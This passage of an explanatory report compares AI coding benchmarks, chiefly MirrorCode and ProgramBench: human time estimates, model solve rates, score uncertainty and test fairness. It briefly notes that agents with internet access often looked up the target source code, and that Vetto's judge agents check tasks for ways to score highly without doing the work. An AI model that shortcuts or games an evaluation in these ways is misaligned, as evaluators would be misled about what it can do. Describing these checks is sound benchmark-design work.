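| `qsv_select` | 87,000 | 261 person-months |

The last two line counts come from Clark. Both programs are larger than the projects Boehm intended this version of the formula for, but his version for larger projects would give even higher estimates. By this formula, one person would need almost 22 years to write `qsv_select`. That figure is absurdly high for a single command, probably because the line count includes much of the qsv toolkit.

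CommonMark and gotree get the same estimate, although the work is quite different. CommonMark is a single converter whose rules affect each other, so changing how it handles lists can break how it handles quotations. gotree consists of many commands that an engineer can mostly finish one at a time. Line counts may help sort programs into broad sizes, but they aren't enough to determine whether gotree would take 2 weeks or 17.

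### What makes the work longer or shorter

The largest unknown is who does the work. A biologist who programs every day with evolutionary trees already knows what most of gotree's commands should do, while a web developer would first have to learn what rerooting a tree means. Similarly, METR (2026) notes in an analysis of coding sessions that people usually work on tasks in their own speciality, so they take less time than an average experienced engineer would.

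Familiarity probably matters less for long tasks than METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests. Newcomers spend much of the extra time learning the field, which they only have to do once. If a newcomer to gotree needs two weeks to learn the field, a two-week job takes twice as long, but a 17-week job takes only 12% longer.

The time also depends on the programming language. An engineer who has used Go for years can start at once, but most engineers would have to learn Ada first. In either language, the ban on third-party packages adds work that people rarely do in their jobs.

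The visible tests would save a person time, as they do an agent, because finding out what the last change broke is slow without them. The reference binary would help too, because a person could run it to see how the program should behave instead of having to ask someone.

Exact matching has the opposite effect, and it is central to a disagreement about `cal`. In an online discussion of MirrorCode, one commenter called `cal` "totally routine" and expected most sophomores, or second-year university students, to be able to write "a perfectly good cal". One of MirrorCode's developers doubted this and would bet against a more precise version of the claim. In that version, an average computer science student works full-time for three days, with no AI and only the language's standard library, and writes a program that matches the output of `cal` on all 1,365 test cases.

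They may both be right, since they were describing different tasks. A student who knows the leap-year rules can write a program that prints a correct calendar in an afternoon. That program would be good enough for everyday use, but it would fail MirrorCode over a missing space or a differently worded error message. The student would spend most of the three days fixing such details and could still miss one.

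The same distinction affects the estimate for gotree. An engineer asked how long it would take to write "a program like gotree" will probably think of one that works, and give a figure that is too low for an exact copy. The page's range is for "this same task", which should include exact matching, but people find it hard to estimate how long undiscovered details will take.

### What a real human baseline would require

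To replace the guess with a measurement, someone would have to time people doing the same work with the same materials, restrictions and scoring as the agents, and without any help from AI. Epoch AI's conditions for agents are clear enough to copy.

Models learn much of the Go manual in training, but most programmers look things up as they work, so people working without the internet would need an offline copy for a fair comparison. People and models should also have to reach the same standard, as they do in METR's studies. The best AI versions of gotree each failed one test. If the organisers count those as finished, they should stop timing a person whose version does equally well. Otherwise, the person could spend days more looking for one last obscure difference that the models didn't have to find.

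The organisers would also have to plan for people who don't finish. Clark would bet that only a fraction of talented programmers could rebuild a sophisticated program this way. If three people out of ten finish, their average time reflects only unusually able people. The organisers could record when the other seven stopped and use survival analysis, a statistical method that counts someone who gives up after ten weeks as needing more than ten weeks.

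One successful attempt wouldn't settle much. If people rebuilding gotree vary as much as they do on METR's tasks, the noise that METR measured implies the following precision:

| Successful attempts | 80% chance that the result is within |
|---|---|
| 1 | a factor of 2.7 |
| 3 | a factor of 1.8 |
| 10 | a factor of 1.4 |

The current estimate is 2–17 weeks. Timing one engineer on the same work would narrow that range only slightly, but the estimate would then be based on a measurement. Timing three would narrow it considerably.

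At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, an attempt that lasts 2 to 17 weeks costs between $4,000 and $34,000. If half the attempts fail, as they did on METR's longer tasks, three successes require about six attempts. Those six attempts would cost between $24,000 and $204,000 for one of the 25 programs, assuming failed attempts last as long as successful ones. The organisers would also have to find experienced engineers willing to work for up to four months without AI.

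Starting with small programs would be cheaper. Paying ten students to spend three days each rebuilding `cal` would cost about $12,000 at the same rate, and would settle that argument. The organisers could ask several engineers to estimate the time beforehand, then compare their estimates with the results. They could then time people on a handful of gotree's commands to get some idea of how long all 40 would take, if they counted the shared code for reading trees only once.

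A language model could also estimate the human time. METR did this for its analysis of coding sessions but had only 34 known times to check the model against. Epoch AI, which adapted the method to measure the effort behind code changes, reports that in METR's check the model's figures were within a factor of 2 to 3 of human estimates. Such a model could estimate all 25 programs quickly. However, agreement with human estimates can't show whether the human estimates are right, and there is still no measured time for a program the size of gotree to check them against.

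## Which programs models have rebuilt on MirrorCode

AI agents have rebuilt gotree, one of the target programs, in several programming languages, and their best versions fail only one test. Nobody has timed a person rebuilding it. Models have done much worse on other target programs. The apparent rate of improvement also depends on which programs are included in the scores.

### The gotree result

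Biologists use gotree to work with phylogenetic trees, which show how species or virus samples descend from common ancestors. They usually store a tree as one line of text with nested brackets. In `((human:6,chimp:6):2,gorilla:8);` the inner brackets group humans with chimpanzees, and the number after each colon is a branch length, here in millions of years. Most of gotree's 40 or so commands read trees in this format and change, measure or compare them.

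A command that removes the chimpanzee from the tree must also remove the branching point left with a single branch and join the two branches that met there. The result is `(human:8,gorilla:8);` because the joined branches have a total length of 6 + 2 = 8. If the reference binary prints that line, a version that prints `8.0` or puts the gorilla first fails the test. The agent has to get such details right in every command, including those that biologists rarely use.

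The original gotree has about 16,000 lines of Go. Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt it by 10 April 2026, when Epoch AI and METR announced their first results. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it again for the June release, in a 14-hour run that cost $251. The task would take a person an estimated 2–17 weeks. According to the release, which Clark quotes, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages.

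None of these versions counts as a solve under MirrorCode's rule, because even the best passed only 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Epoch AI appears to describe the same failure for all of them. If agents that worked separately all failed the same test, bad luck is unlikely to be the cause. Either the behaviour is very hard to discover from outside or the test is faulty, and further runs of the same models would probably pass no more than 2,000 tests.

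The rebuilt versions of gotree, MirrorCode's best-known success, don't count toward any model's solve rate under the strict rule. If Epoch AI counted them, Opus 4.7's June score could rise by up to four percentage points, because gotree is one of 25 programs.

### The scores in June

Epoch AI announced a solve rate of 56% for Opus 4.7, the best of the models it tested. The Decoder gives the other scores:

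| Model | Solve rate in June | Equivalent number of programs out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 32% | 8 |
| Leading models of a year earlier | about 30% | 7 or 8 |

The last column assumes that every program has the same weight in the score. A program that a model solves in half its runs adds half a program to the total, so the figure for Opus 4.7 doesn't mean that it solved exactly 14 programs and failed the other 11.

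Counting every program that any model solved at least once gives a higher figure, 17 of 25 (68%). gotree must be one of the four other programs with a run above 99%. The count of 17 reflects the best results from many attempts with several models, so the solve rate is a better guide to what a single attempt will produce.

In an online discussion before the June release, one of MirrorCode's developers wrote that Opus 4.6 could rebuild almost every program up to gotree's size, or about 15 to 20 programs. The newer Opus 4.7 has a June score equivalent to only 14, so the developer was presumably including near-perfect versions, or programs that the model solved only in some runs.

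The Small programs account for much of every June score. A model that solved all ten of them every time, and nothing else, would score 40%. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter complained that the 56% was "heavily skewed towards the simplest tasks". The scoring supports this complaint, since up to 40 of those 56 points could come from Small programs.

The Small programs may not have been as easy as The Decoder's report suggests. It says all the tested models rebuilt them reliably, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored only 32% overall. By the same arithmetic, if every program has equal weight, Gemini solved the Small ones in at most 80% of its runs, and in fewer if it solved anything larger. The Decoder may therefore be calling models reliable despite quite a few failures, or Epoch AI may have weighted the programs differently in June.

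### The easiest and the hardest programs

The published results name only some of the 25 programs:

| Target program | What it does | Result by June |
|---|---|---|
| `uuid` | creates and handles unique identifiers | every model rebuilt it reliably |
| `cal` | prints calendars | within reach of the leading models of a year earlier |
| gotree | works with phylogenetic trees | the best versions failed one test of 2,001 |
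| Pkl | runs Apple's configuration language | Opus 4.7 rebuilt it |
| mailauth | authenticates emails | models struggled |
| `giac_subset` | does symbolic mathematics | models struggled |
| ruff | checks and formats Python code | models struggled most |

The three hardest programs have little in common, and exact matching probably causes a different problem in each. ruff checks code against hundreds of error and style rules and also rewrites it in a uniform layout. A rebuilt version that breaks long lines in slightly different places will fail every test that contains such a line, even if its layout is just as readable.

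An agent that rebuilds `giac_subset`, a symbolic mathematics program, has to work out how the original orders and simplifies its results, as well as the mathematics. For example, `(x-1)*(x+1)` and `(x+1)*(x-1)` are equal, but only the one that the reference binary prints will pass.

mailauth checks whether an email really comes from the domain it claims to come from, partly by verifying digital signatures. Without third-party packages, an agent may have to write the cryptographic functions itself, and a single wrong step in a signature check makes valid signatures look forged.

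It is unclear whether any model has rebuilt Pkl. In April, a run on Pkl used its full budget of 1 billion tokens without finishing. Clark quotes the June release as saying that Opus 4.7 "reimplemented pkl", which has 61,000 lines, nearly four times as many as gotree. But The Decoder reports that no model solved any Large program.

The two accounts are compatible if Pkl is in the Medium bucket. They are also compatible if Pkl is Large and Opus 4.7's version narrowly missed a full solve, since the release describes the gotree versions as successful too. Pkl is therefore good evidence that a model can rebuild a program much larger than gotree, but the rebuilt version may not have received a perfect score. If The Decoder is right about the Large programs, the agent that worked on one for 19 days fell short of a full solve.

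### Why GPT-5.5 has scores of 44% and 10%

Since June, Epoch AI has moved to the leaderboard configuration, which leaves out the Small programs. An August 2026 press account gives leaderboard scores of 64% for Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, and 10% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 44% in June, before the change, so its two scores are not directly comparable.

Its results on the 15 larger programs were already poor in June. A score of 44% on 25 programs is equivalent to 11 solved programs, and at least nine of those were probably Small:

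| Model | June total | Larger programs solved, if it solved all ten Small ones | Larger programs solved, if it solved nine Small ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 of 25 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 25 | 1 of 15 (7%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

On either assumption, GPT-5.5's June result on the larger programs is within about 3 points of its leaderboard score, so removing the Small programs is enough to explain the whole apparent decline.

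The other changes could have raised or lowered the score. Ada's share rose from a sixth of the Small and Medium tasks in June to about half of the leaderboard, which probably lowers scores. The seven-day limit can also lower scores, while the larger token budget can raise them.

The change of configuration also distorts comparisons between models. Fable 5's 64% is eight points above Opus 4.7's 56%, but Opus 4.7 probably scored about 30% on the larger programs alone in June, so the gain on those programs may be more than 30 points.

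### What Fable 5 must have solved

Even without results for each program, Fable 5's 64% score implies that it solved some programs that no model had solved in June. A model that solved nine of the 15 programs every time, and none of the others, would score 60%, so Fable 5 must have solved at least ten programs at least once. If the 17 programs solved by June included all ten Small ones, only seven of these 15 had a perfect run then, so Fable 5 solved at least three new ones.

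The three new solves need not include a Large program. In June, models had come within 1% of solving four programs, including gotree, and a better model could have gained three solves by fixing the last few errors in those. Fable 5 could have reached 64% on Medium programs alone unless at least six of the 15 programs are Large, in which case it must have solved at least one Large program.

The press account also gives results by language, 64% for one and 61% for the other. These average 62.5% rather than 64%, but the account isn't necessarily wrong. Epoch AI says that two programs depart from the usual pairing of Go and Ada. If the language figures leave those two out, they cover only 13 programs. The total would then come to 64% if Fable 5 succeeded in about 74% of its runs on the other two:

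(13 × 62.5% + 2 × 74%) / 15 ≈ 64%

A 74% success rate on two programs is plausible, but this is only one possible explanation. Differences of one or two points between languages are too small to show which language is harder.

### How uncertain the scores are

Epoch AI draws error bars of one standard error on either side of each leaderboard score. The standard error measures how far a score would typically be from the true value because of chance. A MirrorCode score depends on chance because Epoch AI could have picked other programs, and because a model could have done better or worse in its runs on the same programs.

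The choice of programs matters most if a model always solves some programs and never solves the rest. With 15 programs and a solve rate of 64%, the standard error is then:

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 15) ≈ 0.124, or about 12 percentage points

At the other extreme, a model might have the same 64% chance of success in every run, whatever the program. All 90 runs would then provide independent information, and the standard error would be much smaller:

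√(0.64 × 0.36 / 90) ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percentage points

MirrorCode is probably closer to the first case, because in June models solved some programs repeatedly and had no perfect run on eight others. With 15 programs, the estimate of how well Fable 5 rebuilds programs of this general kind has a standard error of 12 points. A range of two standard errors either side of its score runs from about 39% to 89%.

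The score is a much more precise estimate of Fable 5's performance on these same 15 programs. If Epoch AI repeated the whole evaluation, the result could change only because of chance variation between runs. The standard error would be at most 5 points, and it would be zero if the model either always or never solved each program.

Some differences between models are clear despite this uncertainty. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 54 points on the leaderboard. Even if the two models' results on each program were unrelated, the standard error of that gap would be about 15 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

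The ranking from June is less certain. Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 12 points, or three programs. Suppose Opus 4.7 solved every program that GPT-5.5 solved, plus three more. If the models were equally good, each of those three programs would have been equally likely to go to either model, and all three would go to the same model one time in four. Opus 4.7 led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by six programs, for which the same calculation gives one time in 32. Opus 4.7 was therefore very probably better than Gemini at these tasks, but its lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to the choice of programs.

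### How fast models are improving

The best evidence of progress is Epoch AI's June comparison of current models with the leading models of a year earlier, which scored about 30%. The older models were probably GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, since The Decoder compares their costs with their successors' costs on the same tasks. Running old and new models on the same programs avoids the problem that made GPT-5.5 seem to decline.

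In one year the best score rose from about 30% to 56%, a gain of six or seven programs, which is more than the uncertainty in the scores can easily explain. The score nearly doubled, but that ratio depends on the mix of programs. According to Epoch AI, the older models could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. If all the programs they solved were Small, they would have scored 0% on the 15 programs in the leaderboard, where Opus 4.7 would have scored about 30%.

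Models seem to have kept improving between the June evaluation and the August scores. On the 15 larger programs, the best score rose from roughly 30% for Opus 4.7 to 64% for Fable 5. Changes to the token budget, time limit and languages could account for some of this. They apparently made little difference to GPT-5.5, which scored an estimated 7–13% on the larger programs in June and 10% on the leaderboard under the new rules. But they may have helped Fable 5 more, because a strong agent may use another 9 billion tokens to find its last few errors, while a weak agent that is stuck gains nothing from them. Running Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 under the same rules would measure the improvement directly.

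These results aren't enough to calculate a rate of progress and project it forward. The June comparison covers only two points in time, so it can't show whether models improved steadily or in one jump. Solve rates also have no natural unit. A rise from 30% to 56% might mean that models can handle programs three times larger, or that they make fewer small mistakes on programs they could already nearly rebuild. METR's time horizons avoid this problem by using how long tasks take people, but for MirrorCode's larger programs those times are only estimates.

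The August account came too early to include Anthropic's Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's newsletter of 8 October 2026 lists other recent benchmark news but no new MirrorCode result. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra scored 164 on an Epoch AI index of software engineering benchmarks. These scores don't show whether either model has solved ruff or any of the Large programs.

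MirrorCode may also be unable to measure much more progress. In his account of the June results, Clark called it "perhaps a little too easy". Fable 5 has solved at least ten of the 15 leaderboard programs at least once. A model that solves all 15 every time will score 100%, and MirrorCode won't be able to measure further improvement, such as the ability to rebuild a program ten times the size of ruff.

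## ProgramBench: rebuilding programs without seeing any tests

In May 2026, a month before the full release of MirrorCode, Yang and colleagues published results that seem to contradict it. They asked nine models to rebuild the 200 programs in ProgramBench, and no model fully rebuilt any of them. One of the nine was Claude Opus 4.6, which had already rebuilt gotree for MirrorCode.

Both benchmarks give the agent documentation and a reference binary. The main difference is that an agent in ProgramBench never sees a test.

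### Turning a repository into a task

Epoch AI checks MirrorCode's programs by hand, which limits how many it can include. Yang and colleagues wanted a process that could turn almost any suitable open-source project into a task, so they had an agent do most of the work. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold whose only tool is the command line, and let it spend up to $3 on each of three jobs.

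The agent first compiles the project and records the commands that worked. It then writes behavioural tests, which run the program and check effects a user could observe, such as printed text, created files or the exit code (a number that signals success or failure). The agent can read the source code for this job. It measures line coverage, the share of source lines that run at least once during the tests, and keeps writing tests for the lines it has missed. For example, if no test reaches the code that handles empty input files, the agent can add a test with an empty file.

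Coverage guidance greatly increased the number of tests. When Yang and colleagues asked an agent only for a comprehensive test suite, it wrote about 28 tests per program. Six prompts, each about one kind of behaviour, raised the average to about 52. With the guidance, the median was 750. About a fifth of the final tests come from the projects' own test suites.

High coverage doesn't guarantee good tests, because a line can run without any test checking its result. A test that only confirms that `--help` exits without an error would accept a program that prints nothing. An automatic checker therefore flags such tests, along with those that look for very short text or accept either of two outputs, and the agent has to revise them. The checker cut the average share of a program's tests that a useless dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. Yang and colleagues then discarded every test that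 the dummy still passed or that the original program didn't pass consistently.

Finally, the agent removes the source code and anything else that reveals how the program works. The documentation goes into a fresh environment with the compiled program, which later agents can run but not read. Yang and colleagues also include files that an agent couldn't easily make, such as images and audio recordings.

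### How thorough the tests are

On a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the source lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. But most of the projects' own tests check individual pieces of code and were not meant to exercise the whole program.

Twelve projects have a dedicated suite that tests the finished program, which allows a fairer comparison. On these projects, median coverage was 67% for the generated tests and 73% for the developers' own. The generated tests did at least as well on six of the twelve but trailed by more than 10 percentage points on four. One of those four was FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The generated tests covered 47% of its lines, compared with 59% for the developers' tests. A rebuilt FFmpeg could therefore get a perfect score even though the generated tests cover less than half of the original's code.

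Some tests are also less strict than MirrorCode's, which compare all of a program's output character for character. One test for the compression tool zstd compresses random data, damages one byte of the result and checks that the program then reports an error, whatever its wording. The rebuilt program compresses the data itself, so it would pass this test even if it used its own compression format, although it might fail others.

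### The programs and the rules

ProgramBench has 200 target programs and 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 tests per program. The programs have a median of 8,635 lines of code, and the smallest has 212. The largest are FFmpeg, the SQLite database and the interpreter for the PHP programming language, but most are much smaller tools for searching text, managing files or formatting code. Yang and colleagues count 1.8 million lines in FFmpeg when they rate its difficulty, and 486,000 when they measure test coverage without its dependencies.

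The original projects are mostly in Rust, Go, C or C++. An agent may use any language, and models chose Python in 36% of runs. The agent has no internet access because models with access often looked up the source code.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode in June |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | none | 66% on average |
| Programming language | the agent's choice | fixed for each task |
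| Time limit | 6 hours | none |
| Other limit | 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens on most programs |

A step is one turn in which the model issues a command and reads the result. The scaffold cuts the middle out of any result longer than 10,000 characters, and it warns the agent when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain.

ProgramBench counts a program as resolved if it passes every test, the same standard as a full solve in MirrorCode. A program that passes at least 95% of the tests is "almost resolved".

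### What nine models achieved in May

| Model | Resolved | Almost resolved | Average share of tests passed | Average calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 51.2% | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 52.0% | 260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 48.5% | 475 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.3% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 32.4% | 89 |
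| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 30.0% | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 16.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 15 |

Opus 4.7 has the best headline score, with six programs almost resolved. Opus 4.6 almost resolved five but passed slightly more tests on average, so these results don't justify ranking either model above the other.

Few runs came close to passing every test. The median run passed 32% of its tests, and fewer than 5% of runs passed more than 90%. In about 18% of runs, the new program passed almost none of its tests.

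Yang and colleagues rated each program's difficulty by its number of lines of code and dependencies (third-party packages). Every model did worse on harder programs. Opus 4.6 passed 74% of the tests on the 28 easiest programs and 25% on the 29 hardest. Largely the same programs were hard for all the models. They did best on small utilities such as gron, which breaks structured data into lines that are easy to search, and badly on FFmpeg and PHP.

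### How the code differed from the originals

Because agents design everything themselves, their code shows how they organise a program when nobody tells them how. Yang and colleagues compared it with the original code for the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The new programs had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, against 3,068 lines and 15 files in the originals. Most had all or nearly all of their code in a few top-level files, without the nested folders the original developers had used.

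The models also wrote far fewer functions, and made them longer:

| Model | Functions in the original | Functions in the model's version | Average length in the original | Average length in the model's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 lines | 29 lines |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 lines | 35 lines |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 lines | 42 lines |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 lines | 26 lines |

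The originals differ from row to row because each model passed the 75% mark on different programs.

A rebuilt program may be shorter because it does less, rather than because it is neater. One that fails a quarter of its tests is probably missing features, and the original may have others that no test covers. Language also affects length, since Python usually needs fewer lines than C for the same job. The new versions were typically about a fifth as long as originals written in C or C++, and about half as long as those written in Rust.

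The preference for a few large files is harder to dismiss, but it may reflect the instructions more than the models' abilities. The tests don't measure how an agent arranges its code, and no colleague has to read it. Some programmers who discussed the results online said they also like to work in one large file.

### The contradiction with MirrorCode

When ProgramBench appeared, Adamczewski wrote in an online discussion that its results were very different from MirrorCode's, where Opus 4.6 had rebuilt almost every program up to gotree's size. He suspected that the ProgramBench team was "under-eliciting" the models, or running them in a way that left some of their ability unused, that the tasks were unfair or impossible, or both. He was finishing a competing benchmark at the time and said he had not yet looked into the cause.

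The size of the target programs can't be the main reason. gotree has about 16,000 lines, nearly twice ProgramBench's median, so well over half of ProgramBench's programs should be small enough for Opus 4.6 to rebuild. If Opus 4.6 could rebuild almost every program of that size under any conditions, it would have resolved about 100 of the 200. It resolved none, and it failed about a quarter of the tests on the 28 easiest programs.

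The programs differ in kind as well as size. ProgramBench includes many interactive tools that fill the terminal window and respond to single key presses. These are awkward for an agent to operate, though two of them, the file manager nnn and the search tool fzf, are among the programs on which models scored highest. Dependencies could be a bigger obstacle, since the median program has ten and an agent without internet access may have to write their functions itself. But models have rebuilt many of the programs in MirrorCode, which creates the same problem by banning third-party packages.

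Both benchmarks require every test to pass, so strict scoring doesn't explain the difference in results either. According to The Decoder, models that fail on MirrorCode still typically pass at least 90% of a program's tests. The strongest models on ProgramBench passed about half, so they left much more of the work undone.

### Hidden tests and early stopping

An agent in MirrorCode can call `evaluate_testcases` at any time to see which tests its program fails. In ProgramBench, the agent has to think of its own inputs, run them on both programs and decide when it has checked enough. If it never tries a certain option, it has no sign that anything is missing.

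Agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, usually long before they reached the time or step limit. Nearly all the other runs ran out of time, and only one reached the limit of 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits didn't hold the models back.

That is true of these runs, but six hours may still be too short. Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours to rebuild gotree, so ProgramBench's time limit would have stopped that run less than halfway through. The limit also affected Opus 4.6 more than the overall figure suggests. It ran out of time on 29 of the 200 programs (14.5%), which was most of the timeouts across all nine models.

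GPT-5.4 is the extreme case of early stopping. It typically wrote almost all of its code in a single turn, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. A program written in one go and never corrected would rarely match another program exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked more gradually, changing existing files about 18 times per run, and the share of tests it passed was 10 percentage points higher.

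ProgramBench agents probably stop early because they can't see the tests. An agent that could see two-thirds of the tests would discover that its program failed half of them, and would have an obvious reason to continue. Without that information, it may submit a poor program because it believes the work is finished. Researchers could measure how much this matters by running MirrorCode's programs without visible tests, or by showing ProgramBench agents some of theirs.

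### Whether more spending would help

Runs that stop early also cost little. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program in ProgramBench, compared with $251 for its run on gotree.

Yang and colleagues found little sign that spending more produced better programs. Across all runs, the correlation between cost and the share of tests passed was 0.21, so cost accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores (0.21² ≈ 0.04). Most of this weak relationship exists because stronger models tend to take more steps.

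This evidence has two weaknesses. Agents probably work longest on the programs they find hardest, which would hide a benefit from the extra work. Almost all the runs were also cheap by MirrorCode's standards, and comparing $2 runs with $20 runs can't show what happens at $250, especially if the agent has no tests to guide its work.

A result from a newer model suggests that longer reasoning can help. The paper's May results came from each developer's default settings. On 12 May, six days after the paper's date, ProgramBench team member Lieret (2026) announced the first resolved program in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. GPT-5.5 succeeded at both its high and extra-high reasoning settings, which let the model think for longer. The lower settings failed, according to SuanNi in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*. One program is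 too few to estimate the size of the effect, but success at both higher settings is unlikely to be pure luck.

### Whether the tests are fair

Many readers thought no agent could pass ProgramBench's tests because the agent that wrote them could read the source code, while the agent being tested cannot. The test writer might test an obscure feature that nobody would know about without seeing the code.

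Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection in their paper, arguing that every task is solvable by construction because the agent can run any tested command on the reference binary. They consider thinking of those commands part of the benchmark's difficulty. They also audited all 200 programs and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation.

In the audit, Yang and colleagues also looked for outputs that depend on hidden technical choices. For example, a calculator might give a different last decimal place if it adds numbers in a different order. They identified five programs where this could matter, including the molecular simulator GROMACS and two tools for map data, but found that none of those programs' tests relied on such details.

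To keep its benchmark fair, the MirrorCode team selects programs that it thinks a human engineer could feasibly rebuild. Yang and colleagues consider that judgement too subjective to apply to hundreds of programs. They point out that whether the eighth decimal place matters depends on whether the program is calculating the path of a satellite. They therefore treat all consistent behaviour of the reference binary as part of the specification.

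Critics have found at least one apparent exception to the audit, in seqtk, a small toolkit for biologists who work with DNA sequences. One critic found that its tests use two subcommands that don't appear in the documentation given to the agent. One of them, `kfreq`, counts short patterns in a sequence. An agent could theoretically discover it by trying all 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) possible five-letter names, so the feature is observable, as the paper requires, but no sensible engineer would find it this way.

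Documentation is a wider problem for the largest programs. Another reader inspected the files for FFmpeg and found only a short introduction that directs users to the full documentation online, which the agent can't reach. FFmpeg can list many of its own options, but the agent would still have to work out complicated audio and video formats from examples. Specifying these formats normally takes hundreds of pages.

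Another complaint was about tests marked as failing on the original program. One suite had 79 of them, about 10% of its tests. These tests probably don't affect the scores, because ProgramBench ignores them, but they do show that the agent's tests needed a lot of filtering.

Unfair tests could easily prevent full solves, since one impossible test makes a program unsolvable, but they can't explain the low averages. They would have to make up almost half of the benchmark's tests to hold Opus 4.6 to 52% on their own. Another commenter estimated that about 25 programs contain behaviour that nobody could reasonably discover. Even if that is right, the models also failed to resolve the other 175.

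MirrorCode's visible tests reduce this problem as well. Suppose a program has three tests for an undocumented command, and the agent has a 66% chance of seeing each one. The chance that it sees none of them is 0.34³, or about 4%. In the other 96% of cases, it learns that the command exists and can try it on the reference binary. An undocumented feature that would be unfair to test in ProgramBench may therefore be fair to test in MirrorCode, though still difficult.

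Exact copying is hard for people too. Yang and colleagues did no human trials, but they guess that an average program could take a person or a team days, weeks or months. An engineer who tried to rebuild some of MirrorCode's programs as a human comparison could not recall ever getting a perfect score, even after using a tool that generated many test inputs. The engineer added that the team spent much of its time removing unfair programs. That selection probably explains some of the gap between the benchmarks.

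### What ProgramBench Vetted changed

Vetto built *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks based on the same idea, to fix such problems. Vetto recommends tasks of this type for training AI models, so it has an interest in presenting its production process as better than ProgramBench's. Its account of what can go wrong is useful, but it isn't an independent audit of ProgramBench.

The original relied on one model to write its tests. Vetto uses five, in up to 15 separate attempts per program, so that what any one model overlooks matters less. Some of these attempts inevitably test the same things, so Vetto then removes duplicates. This matters most for partial credit, since a perfect program passes with or without the duplicates. If 200 of a program's 800 tests check slight variations of one simple option, an agent earns a quarter of the score for getting that option right.

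Vetto also checks each task repeatedly while building it. Agents called judges inspect the compiled program, the agent's working environment and the tests. They look for leaked source code, unfair tests and ways to get a high score without doing the work. Other agents, called doctors, repair the faults, and the judges inspect the task again. If the repairs keep failing, a human reviewer can fix the task, give the doctor new instructions or reject the task. People also choose the original programs and make the final decision on each task.

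These checks address unfair tests but not the other possible causes of low scores. Vetto kept ProgramBench's standard scaffold settings, and its agents still have to investigate the program themselves. If a model did much better on these 50 tasks than on original tasks of similar difficulty, unfair tests would seem a more important cause of the low scores. A similar result would suggest that the cause is more in how the agents work.

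### Scores since May

The program GPT-5.5 resolved was cmatrix, which fills the terminal with falling green characters like those in the film *The Matrix*. Lead author John Yang told Snorkel AI, a data company, that the model had written its version entirely in Python, unlike the original. Lieret reported that one of the two successful runs used Python and the other used C.

cmatrix is one of the 28 easiest programs. The animation is random, so a test can't compare it character by character with a recorded answer, and the tests probably concentrate on the program's options and messages. The result is a long way from rebuilding SQLite. But it proves that an agent can pass a complete ProgramBench suite without seeing any of it, so hidden tests make the task harder without making it impossible. It also rules out the strongest version of the fairness objection, in which every suite contains at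 least one impossible test.

Other organisations have since published their own results, which are difficult to compare. A Stanford University database of ProgramBench results covers 12 models in 15 sets of runs, and records both resolved and almost resolved programs. Mercor, another data company, uses 100 ProgramBench tasks and reports a highest score of 4.3%, but doesn't specify whether this is the share of programs resolved or almost resolved. The score is a clear improvement on the May results if it measures resolved programs, but barely higher than Opus 4.7's 3.0% in May if it measures almost resolved ones. One attempt at each of 100 tasks would give a whole-number percentage, so the figure is probably an average over several attempts.

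A much larger rise would help distinguish between the explanations for the gap with MirrorCode. If a later model almost resolved most of the 200 programs under the same rules, neither the programs' size nor the lack of visible tests could be preventing a nearly complete rebuild. The low scores in May would then have come mainly from the models and how they worked at the time.

Such a result would be much weaker evidence about whether the tests are unfair. A program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still count as almost resolved, so a model could miss a few undocumented commands and still reach that threshold. The share of programs fully resolved is a better measure of fairness. If models repeatedly fall just short of 100% on the same programs because they always fail the same tests, those tests are the obvious ones to check for faults.

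In the Snorkel AI interview, Yang recalled that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. Models went on to solve about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, so the sceptics were wrong about most of it. But OpenAI's audit found that many of the problems its model kept failing were faulty.

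## What a long run costs and how the budget changes the score

Most of the cost of a long run comes from text the model has already read. A language model keeps no memory between steps, so each time the agent runs a command, the scaffold resends the whole context, including the instructions, the earlier commands and their results. The model may then write only a line or two. If the context averages 100,000 tokens, the scaffold sends the model a billion tokens over 10,000 steps.

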